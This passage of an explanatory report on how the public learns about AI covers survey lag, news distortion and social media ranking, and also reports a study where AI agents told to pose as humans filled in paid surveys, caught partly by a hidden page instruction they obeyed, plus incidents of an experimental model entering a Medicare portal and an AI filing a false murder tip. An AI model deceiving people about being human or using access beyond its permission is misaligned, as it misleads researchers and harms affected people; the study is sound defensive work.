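| University of Wisconsin–Madison | October 2025 | June 2026 | 8 months |
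| LEAP, eighth survey | April–May 2026 | June 2026 | 1 month |
| YouGov, US adults | 18–21 September 2026 | September 2026 | days |

Other reports then reuse the results, so some readers see them even later. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index took its figures for the gap between experts and the public from Pew's 2024 survey, in which 73 per cent of experts but only 23 per cent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) summarised the Index on 15 April 2026, when the public's answers were twenty months old. On METR's trend, the tasks AI could complete had become about 25 times longer in that time. Both groups may have changed their minds since the survey, so the gap may now be wider or narrower.

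The delay matters more for some questions than for others. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly moved since 2023, so last year's figure is still a fair guide. Old survey answers about what AI can do are a poor guide to what people think now, but they are still useful for judging how well people were keeping up at the time.

Part of the delay comes from careful work. Pew recruits people from randomly chosen home addresses, and academic teams spend months checking and analysing their data. Polls that appear within days often use panels of people who signed up online, which are easier for bots to join.

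### When an AI agent fills in the questionnaire

Many online surveys pay participants a small sum, which gives dishonest ones a reason to have an AI agent read the pages, choose the answers and click the buttons for them. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. They took a survey about AI that they had already given to 3,242 Americans and had nine agents complete it 40 times each. They gave every agent an invented age and gender and told it to say it was human.

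The survey had paid people £0.75, or about a dollar. Three of the agents used free software on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity. Five more cost between 4 and 60 cents per survey, and only one, at $1.81, cost more than it would have earned. These figures leave out the computer and setup time, so they don't prove that cheating is profitable on a large scale, but cost alone is unlikely to stop it.

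No single check caught all nine:

- The bot detector from the internet company Cloudflare caught none of them.
- Google's reCAPTCHA caught two commercial agents every time but never caught three others.
- A record of attempts to paste text caught two more commercial agents every time and nobody else.
- An instruction in the page that people couldn't see, but that some agents obeyed, caught the other five every time.

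Together, the last three checks would have caught all 360 attempts. They might not do so again, because the researchers hadn't tried to adapt the agents to evade them, as a determined cheat would. The agents' written answers also made them easier to detect, since these differed from people's answers far more than the agents' ratings did. That doesn't help much with opinion polls, which mostly use tick-box questions.

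The contamination is a particular problem for surveys about AI, because an AI agent may be able to answer the questions correctly. In the Searchlight data, 28 per cent of people knew that a chatbot predicts the next word. If a tenth of the respondents in a new survey were agents that all answered correctly, the result would rise to 35 per cent although nobody had learned anything. The result could also fall if the agents imitated badly informed people.

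This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale so far. Rilla and colleagues say that estimates of the number of agents remain low on most platforms where people do paid online tasks, and that other researchers question whether the contamination is substantial. But the experiment ran in January and February 2026, with models that were already old, and the paper appeared at the end of September. Today's agents are probably better at passing for human.

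### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before all this evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems quickly become more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may commit itself to rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

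Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, this dilemma would remain even if AI stayed easy to change, because a government can't choose a good rule without knowing what the rule should prevent. Companies and researchers can therefore ease the dilemma by sharing evidence sooner.

Even the report that describes the dilemma was soon out of date. In February 2026 it said that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By early May, METR's 80 per cent horizon had reached about three hours.

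One partial solution is an "if-then" commitment, in which a company or government agrees in advance what it will do if a model passes a danger threshold. People can then debate the response before they know whether they will need it. But outsiders can't enforce the commitment unless someone tells them that a model has passed the threshold.

### What companies may keep secret and what they must report

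Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A description of how an AI broke into a website can help another attacker, human or AI, do the same. Anthropic left the names of organisations out of its October report at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent. Rivals can learn from details of how a model works, which is a legitimate concern, but bad publicity also drives away customers, and outsiders can rarely tell which of the two a company is worried about.

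Secrecy limits public understanding even when the motive is good. Anthropic's report describes one type of incident as submitting "a sensitive form on a real website". The Philadelphia tip, which gave false information about a murder, seems to be an incident of this type, but most people would picture something milder from that description. The public knows what the form was because the police told them.

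The strongest case for disclosure is the case for telling the victim. Services Australia couldn't repair a weakness that nobody had told it about, and anyone else could have used it in the meantime. Security researchers solved most of this problem long ago by telling the owner of a faulty system privately and at once, then publishing the details after the owner has had time to fix it, often 90 days. The risk of helping attackers is a reason to delay publication, but OpenAI delayed the private warning, which that risk doesn't justify.

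Most disclosure is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, and say that only a few jurisdictions, including California, have begun to turn such practices into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish their safety plans and a report on each new frontier model. They must also summarize for the state any catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public has no right to see those summaries.

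The European Union's AI Act has required companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. But it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when OpenAI's experimental model got into the Medicare portal. California's law covers internal use, but its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Neither the Medicare breach nor the Philadelphia tip seems to meet that definition.

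The Australian government wants to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examines reporting obligations and other countries' approaches. If a 15-day rule covering such breaches had been in force in Australia, OpenAI would have had to report this one by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because the 15 days would have started only then.

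## What happens to AI findings on their way through the news?

Even after a company or laboratory publishes a finding about AI, most people hear about it through several intermediaries. Someone summarises the paper, a journalist writes up the summary, an editor adds a headline, and readers repeat the headline to one another. Each of them has to leave something out. They usually omit the conditions under which the result held, the comparison group, how uncertain the result was, and any later correction.

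### From the paper to the headline

Findings can lose detail as early as the researchers' own summary. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the fifth survey of its LEAP panel along with a short blog post. One question was when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group and added only that people debated what the achievement would mean.

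Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the full report gave their reasons. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024. Many questions were about weather, sport and finance, where good data matters more than judgement. So many AI systems take the test that one might pass by luck. Some of the people who gave early dates therefore thought that passing would prove little, but readers of the post couldn't have known this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down their rivals. In a different comparison, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie.

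The best evidence on how much early summaries matter comes from health news. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. When a press release wrongly presented a correlation as a cause, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when the release got it right. This suggests that much of what people blame on the press starts at the university, though it doesn't prove that the journalists copied the error.

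Headlines leave out more because they have no room for conditions. On METR's graph, a "two-hour time horizon" means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts two hours. In a headline, this becomes an AI that works for two hours.

Corrections often come after people have moved on. Hao Peng, Daniel Romero and Emőke-Ágnes Horvát studied online attention to 3,851 scientific papers that journals later retracted. These papers had attracted more attention, including from news outlets, than similar papers that were not retracted. By the time a paper was retracted, people had largely stopped discussing its findings and talked mainly about the retraction itself. Someone who had read about the finding months earlier and lost interest would probably never hear that it was wrong.

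### Who gets quoted

Companies supply much of the news about AI. In 2018, Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60 per cent of articles in six British outlets were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government. In a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. Barakat also noticed that the Times called industry figures "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

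A few companies get most of the attention. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a report by the media-monitoring firm Carma, draws on 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI had 22 per cent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic had 4 per cent. ChatGPT appeared in 36 per cent of all coverage and Claude in 4 per cent. Anyone who learned about AI from these articles would have learned much more about OpenAI's products than about those of Anthropic, a close competitor.

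An article's tone is correlated with its choice of sources. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. They noted whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product discussed, and they counted university researchers who had built the system as having a stake.

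| People quoted | Articles mainly about benefits | Articles mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 12% | 71% |

Part of this pattern must come from journalists choosing sources to suit the story, since a reporter investigating a biased hiring program will naturally look for its critics. But the choice of sources is still a useful clue for readers, because an article that quotes only people who helped build the product will probably be favourable, whatever the product is like.

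Journalists have criticized AI as well as repeating the companies' enthusiasm. Vicsek and colleagues found more language of disappointment than of hype, and over half the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. A study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, also found more criticism than people usually assume. In *AI Hype in Journalism*, Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026) argue that hype comes from digital platforms and the prestige and promises of technology leaders as well as from journalism.

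Cautious coverage can be wrong too. Some of the articles from 2021 and 2022 told readers to lower their expectations because AI would advance in small steps. ChatGPT appeared five months after the last of these articles. Vicsek and colleagues treat the cautious tone as a sign of responsible journalism. It probably was, given what reporters could see at the time, but it prepared readers badly for what came next.

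### Which risks get space

North American news about AI is often negative, largely because North American news is often negative about other subjects too. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to judge the tone of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 other articles from 12 English-language news organisations. An AI article from a North American outlet had a 33 per cent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in China, India and the Middle East. But the North American outlets' articles on other subjects were negative 41 per cent of the time. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message about AI, but this difference fell to five points after adjusting for the outlets' general negativity.

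The news doesn't cover AI risks in proportion to how much people worry about them. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to find 12,385 articles that described harm from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted the harms into seven types. In the American articles, 37 per cent covered social, economic or environmental harm and 31 per cent covered deliberate misuse. About 20 per cent each covered discrimination, misinformation and failures of AI systems. Relying too heavily on AI got the least coverage, at 9 per cent of articles across all six countries.

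Yet when Anthropic surveyed Americans a year later, dependence on AI was their second most common worry. They may have read about it since, or perhaps they had watched a colleague or a child stop trying to write without help. It seems unlikely that the public takes its list of dangers only from the press.

American outlets also covered the safety and failures of AI systems differently depending on their politics. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable AI, such as chatbots with guardrails that break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that was too powerful and could destroy humanity. This makes it more surprising that it is liberals whose fear of extinction has now risen. Either the coverage has changed since 2024 or something else has raised their fear. The comparison is rough because the sample left out paywalled articles and included fewer than 500 from the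 outlets furthest to the right.

### Fewer people follow the news at all

Good reporting can't inform people who don't see it. Jim Egan, lead author of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, says in the institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that 42 per cent of people in the 48 markets surveyed sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29 per cent in 2017. According to Press Gazette (2026), the share who are very or extremely interested in news fell from 59 to just under 46 per cent in five years. In the United States it fell from 67 per cent in 2015 to 48 per cent, and in the United Kingdom from 70 to 37 per cent.

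The people most interested in technology news aren't the most regular readers. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that among young people, men were more interested in science and technology news. But only 64 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 followed any news daily, compared with 87 per cent of those aged 55 and over. An older person who reads a newspaper every morning may therefore see more stories about AI than a student who is much more interested in the subject.

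Irregular reading is especially bad for corrections. Suppose some readers see the news on one day in three, at random, and a false claim and its correction each get one day of equal coverage. Two-thirds of those who saw the claim will miss the correction. In practice more will miss it, because corrections rarely get as much coverage as the claim.

### Four kinds of story about AI

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has proposed a method for judging what one reads about AI. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts claims by three things: valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it is changing). The last covers the technology itself, how quickly people adopt it and how soon it affects society. Four combinations are common in the American media:

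| Story | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

"A Roadmap to AI Utopia", by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, is Hype. The title implies that AI will work, that the results will be good and that someone knows how to get there. Morris answers such stories by arguing that many problems aren't technical. Vaccines didn't end the coronavirus pandemic by themselves, because some people couldn't get them and others refused them.

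An example of Doom is the New York Times headline of 30 May 2023, "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". The leaders had signed a one-sentence statement that gave no probability and no date. Morris thinks some of them meant only that the risk wasn't zero, and that coverage made it sound near. The headline doesn't mention a timeframe, so many readers probably assumed the risk was near.

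In 2026, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote a post called "Turns out Generative AI was a scam". Morris classifies Marcus's commentary as Denial, and answers such stories with evidence of what AI already does well, including programming and mathematics. Morris also sees a contradiction in saying both that AI doesn't work and that it will take people's jobs, but a person can consistently believe both, because an employer can replace a worker with a program that does the job badly.

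The New Yorker's August 2025 headline, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", fits Normalcy. It appeared just after GPT-5 had disappointed many users, and the question was sensible. Thirteen months later, AI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

That headline illustrates the main objection to assuming, as readers naturally do, that the most moderate voice is the most accurate. An older classification by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues would put Normalcy under "balanced risk", but Morris treats speed separately so that readers can see where a moderate story may be extreme. Someone can be fair about AI's benefits and faults today and still badly underestimate next year's AI. The middle of the debate also moves, so a position halfway between the optimists and sceptics of 2023 would look like Denial now.

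Defenders of Normalcy can reasonably answer that they are mostly talking about adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" is the best-known statement of the view, point out that electricity took decades to change how factories worked. A mathematical proof doesn't refute their point about slow adoption, because proving a theorem doesn't require hospitals or schools to reorganise. On Morris's own terms, they could be right about adoption even if they are wrong about the technology.

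VET shows what position a story takes but not whether that position is correct, yet the labels Hype, Doom and Denial imply that it isn't. Morris says Doom stories may lead people to overestimate "extremely low-probability events", but experts disagree about whether the probability is low. Readers would get most of VET's benefit by using its three questions without the four labels.

### Ten problems that were already solved

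Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a list of them online. In October 2025 OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5 to search for published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and it found some.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* shows how the claim grew. The first post was modest. Then the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", which was true. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, turned this into solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. It took only two or three words to change a successful library search into a historic breakthrough.

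| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Weil announces solutions to ten unsolved problems |
| Within days | Bloom calls this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deletes the post |
| 22 October 2025 | A Bloomberg column says GPT-5 had scraped the answers off the internet |
| By May 2026 | AI solves Erdős problem 1196 and disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI publishes AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
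| 20 November 2026 | Two mathematicians, with heavy help from AI, publish a proof of a further result about the same equations |

Bloom quickly and correctly clarified that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing" and that OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake.

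Some commentators then became too dismissive. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and that OpenAI's path to superintelligence looked "ever fuzzier". The answers were already published, but GPT-5 had found papers that the person who maintains the list had missed, and The Decoder thought this useful ability was the real story. A reader of Olson's column could easily have concluded that AI would contribute nothing new to mathematics for years.

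About six months later, Physics World reports, someone solved problem 1196 by putting it directly to a language model. In May, Thomas Bloom and other mathematicians wrote a paper about the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a flat surface. Bloom hadn't changed his standards, but this time the result was new. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, came less than eleven months after Weil's post. Mathematicians still dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves for it, but a computer has checked the proof, so the dispute differs from the one over the ten Erdős problems.

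In October 2025, Weil said that AI had done something it hadn't yet done. Many people took the correction as proof that AI couldn't do such things, and that mistake lasted longer than his.

### What 95 per cent of companies failed at

The most repeated statistic about AI in business exaggerated how often AI projects fail. In July 2025 Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that builds infrastructure for AI agents, released a report, *The GenAI Divide*. Fortune covered it on 18 August under the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". American technology shares fell the next day, and news reports attributed the fall partly to the study and partly to a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that investors were overexcited about AI.

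The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 AI projects that companies had described in public. It gave the share of organisations that had reached each stage with two sorts of AI:

| Stage | General chatbots such as ChatGPT | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into it | 80% | 60% |
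| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put it into successful use | 40% | 5% |

The 95 per cent figure includes the 80 per cent of organisations that never piloted a specialised AI tool, so it is not the failure rate of pilots. Of the 20 per cent that ran a pilot, a quarter (5 per cent of all organisations) succeeded, which is a failure rate of 75 per cent. For general chatbots, which Fortune's headline also covered, the same calculation gives a failure rate of only 20 per cent.

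The report also counted a custom tool as "successful" only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone a little time that nobody measured would count as a failure. The report called its figures "directionally accurate" because they came from interviews rather than company accounts.

Some of the exaggeration was already in the report before Fortune covered it, as with Sumner's press releases. The report opened by saying that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return", which its data didn't show. It then recommended AI agents that learn and work together, the kind of system that Project NANDA develops. The report also found that employees at over 90 per cent of companies used chatbots for work, often on personal accounts. This suggests workers were getting some benefit from AI even where official projects had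 stalled, but the finding was much less likely to reach the headlines.

Critics soon pointed out these problems, but no correction seems to have been as decisive as Bloom's. Bloom could settle the Erdős question in one post because he knew what his own list meant, whereas nobody outside the project had NANDA's interviews. Other surveys gave very different answers. In a Wharton School survey of about 800 business leaders in October 2025, roughly three in four said generative AI was bringing positive returns. That figure is probably too high, because they were judging their own decisions.

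Even a failure rate of 75 per cent would have been bad news for companies selling custom AI in early 2025, and the report may have been right that many projects were poorly planned. But it studied tools from before GPT-5 and before coding agents could do several hours' work. Companies have since replaced those products, so the 95 per cent figure is now out of date as well as misread.

### A discovery with the details left out

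The cryptography case began only this month, so its outcome is still unknown. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and named no algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards weren't affected.

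Bitcoin fell sharply. The news site Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the findings didn't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency, too, saw no immediate threat.

The facts have not shown that the fall in Bitcoin was a mere panic. Bitcoin uses a method based on elliptic curves, not RSA, to prove who owns a coin, so the news about RSA-2048 doesn't settle whether Bitcoin is safe. A price can also reasonably fall because of a danger that turns out not to exist. If investors see a 10 per cent chance that a weakness will make bitcoins worthless, a fall of around 10 per cent makes sense, even if they learn a month later that there is no weakness.

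Here the companies left out the details on purpose, since naming the algorithms might have helped attackers. But the omission also created the conditions for rumour under Allport and Postman's law, which are a very important subject and ambiguous evidence about it. People who want to know whether their bank or savings are at risk have to guess, and some will listen to whoever sounds most certain.

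The public also has to take the discovery on trust from an industry that, fourteen months earlier, had announced ten breakthroughs that weren't real. Anyone who remembers this might well dismiss the statement as advertising. The British agency's confirmation therefore matters, because the agency doesn't sell AI models, has seen more than the public has, and would look foolish if it were wrong.

### Does a false alarm make people ignore the true one?

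People may discount a true report because they remember a false one. The evidence on this is mixed and comes mostly from weather warnings.

In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's decisions. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated before a frost cost far more. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt when no frost came. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

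Evidence from real disasters on the effects of false alarms is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied evacuations in South Carolina before two hurricanes in 1996 and found that a false alarm for the first had little effect on whether people evacuated before the second.

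False alarms could have a stronger or weaker effect with AI news than with weather warnings. A town gets frost every winter, so people can learn how reliable the forecast is. Few readers keep count of claims about AI, so they may judge by one memorable embarrassment. But people who avoid the news or never heard of the Erdős problems have no false alarm to remember.

No experiment seems to have tested the effect with AI news, but a simple one could. Researchers could show one group the story of Weil's deleted post and another an unrelated story, then give both an accurate report of the Navier–Stokes solution and ask how likely it is to be true. A third group could read about the deleted post and the solution, and also learn that a computer had checked the new proof. If that group believed the report as readily as the group that read the unrelated story, the damage from a false alarm would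 be easy to repair.

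## Do social media feeds change what people learn?

About half of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes, according to the Pew Research Center, and a quarter call it their main source. Social media platforms use algorithmic curation, which automatically selects and ranks posts for each user. The companies rank posts mainly by how likely the user is to react to them, whereas newspaper editors choose stories partly by how much they matter.

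### How a feed ranks posts

The feed on X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest to describe, because the company has published much of its code. In August 2026 X added the numbers that decide how much each reaction counts, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces what happens in that code when somebody opens X's main feed, "For You":

1. The program gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers.
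2. For each post, an AI model makes about sixty predictions about this person, such as the chance of a like, a reply or a block, and how many seconds the person will spend looking.
3. The program multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals, for instance by cutting the scores of strangers' posts by a quarter, and sorts the posts. It keeps the top 50, drops any that break the rules on what X may show, and displays 35.

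The third step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p is usually the predicted chance of an action and w is its weight. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, have negative weights.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Suppose one account posts the estimate with its margin and explains that the tasks were unusually tidy. Another posts: "AI now works 66 hours without a break. Your job is next." The weights below are X's from August, including one that Mick, a user, lists in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, his reading of the code. The predictions are invented for one imaginary viewer.

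| Action | Weight | Careful post | Points | Alarming post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| Seconds spent looking | 0.004 | 20 | 0.080 | 8 | 0.032 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| **Total** | | | **0.192** | | **0.266** |

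The viewer is more likely to like the careful post and would spend more than twice as long on it. The alarming post still ranks higher because the viewer is eight times as likely to reply to it, if only to object. With these predictions, the alarming post ranks higher whenever a reply has a weight above about 2.9. X used to give replies a weight of 13.5, which would have made the alarming post's lead five times as large.

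The careful post would rank higher for a viewer whose chance of tapping "not interested" on the alarming post was 0.4 per cent instead of 0.2. The sum does not measure whether a post is true, though X separately filters out some posts and lets users add corrections called Community Notes.

Replies are an ambiguous signal because people reply both to what they value and to what annoys them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 715 X users about their values and compared their For You feeds with the posts of accounts they followed. The ranking was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

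Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, view replies more favourably, treating them as a sign of thought and likes and reposts as quick reactions. Among posts about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to unreliable sites, and 46 per cent on posts linking to reliable ones. X adds all engagement together, so a post can make up for few replies with many likes. When Li and Gao simulated X's ranking with 2,083 other sets of weights, about three-quarters of them gave unreliable sources a larger share of attention. A rule that held a post back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better. But that rule would favour the alarming post in the table, since its replies come from people who want to argue.

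Outsiders can't fully check any of this. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 13 places where the code X released in 2025 relied on a model, list or setting that X had kept back. The August release included the weights, but nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs the published code. The weights also change. By Mick's reading, the weight for a like has since risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" has fallen to −55.72.

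### What happened when researchers changed the feed

The formula explains why users see a post, but not how the post affects them. To measure those effects, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with others whose feeds stay the same.

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. Each ran for three months with more than 20,000 users. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and knowledge barely changed. In another, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on hostility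 towards the other party or on belief in false claims.

A third experiment did change what people knew. When Guess's team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also did worse on questions about recent events, but their attitudes stayed the same.

On X, the ranked feed changed political opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them finished. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became about 5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.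 Switching in the other direction changed neither opinion.

Two further experiments used browser extensions that rearranged the feed on the user's own computer, so the researchers didn't need the company's permission. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic rules. The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days. For a week of that time, during the 2024 election campaign, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party than their comparison group did, and people who saw more felt about two and a half points colder. Hostile posts also made people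 angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers found no such effect in the survey afterwards.

The longest test covered Facebook, X and Reddit. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the same election. One alternative favoured posts that both parties would find valuable, and another added articles from 95 credible news outlets. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100.

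None of the five had a significant effect on how much people knew about the news, including the one that added news. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the participants may have seen too few of the extra articles. They may also have scrolled past them.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to. Nyhan's team could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). Stray and colleagues found an effect on hostility of about 0.03 standard deviations. An effect that small could easily have gone undetected on Facebook in 2020.

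The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds political ones, and these effects may cancel out. Piccardi's extension cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91 per cent and changed almost nothing else. Its results show that hostile posts can affect people, but an ordinary change to the ranking would never remove so many. That explains how Gauthier's team could find no effect of X's real ranking on hostility between the parties.

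The most interesting explanation is that switching a ranked feed off doesn't undo the effects of switching it on. People who moved to X's ranked feed began following conservative activists it had shown them, while people who moved away from it kept following the accounts they had already found, so their feeds changed little. If the same happens on Facebook, Meta's experiment was a poor test of what the ranking had done over the years, because it only switched the ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues also can't rule out that people who use the chronological feed respond differently from other users. Only about a quarter of their participants had been using it, which takes a deliberate choice.

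The results may also depend on when the experiments ran. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during its experiments. The ordinary feed used for comparison therefore contained less misinformation than usual.

### Four ways a feed could do harm

Social media feeds could damage public understanding by spreading false beliefs, making people hostile, scattering their attention, or crowding out slow and technical subjects. The evidence is strongest for hostility, where two experiments found small effects. Hostility matters for learning because people are less willing to accept a fact from someone they dislike.

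The evidence that ranking spreads false beliefs is much weaker. Nyhan's team measured false beliefs and found no change. Gauthier's team found changes in opinion, but a changed opinion about a president isn't evidence of a false belief.

Attention seems to have become more scattered, though feed ranking is probably not the main cause. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that a popular hashtag stayed in Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016, and the researchers found a similar acceleration in cinema ticket sales. None of the feed experiments described here measured whether ranking makes people drop a subject sooner.

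There is good evidence that X's ranking crowds out news. In Gauthier's data, posts from news organisations made up 27 per cent of the chronological feed but only 11 per cent of the ranked one, while the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42 to 52 per cent. The published weights suggest that the ranking also puts long explanations at a disadvantage. A full minute of reading adds 0.24 points to a post's score, about as much as a 5 per cent chance of a reply.

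It is less clear that people know less as a result. Removing reshared posts lowered Facebook users' knowledge of the news, but adding news to feeds didn't raise it. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and those who left knew less about current events than those who stayed, though they were also less polarised. People can learn more from a ranked feed than from no feed, even if the ranked feed contains less news than a chronological one.

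### Do feeds matter less than people think?

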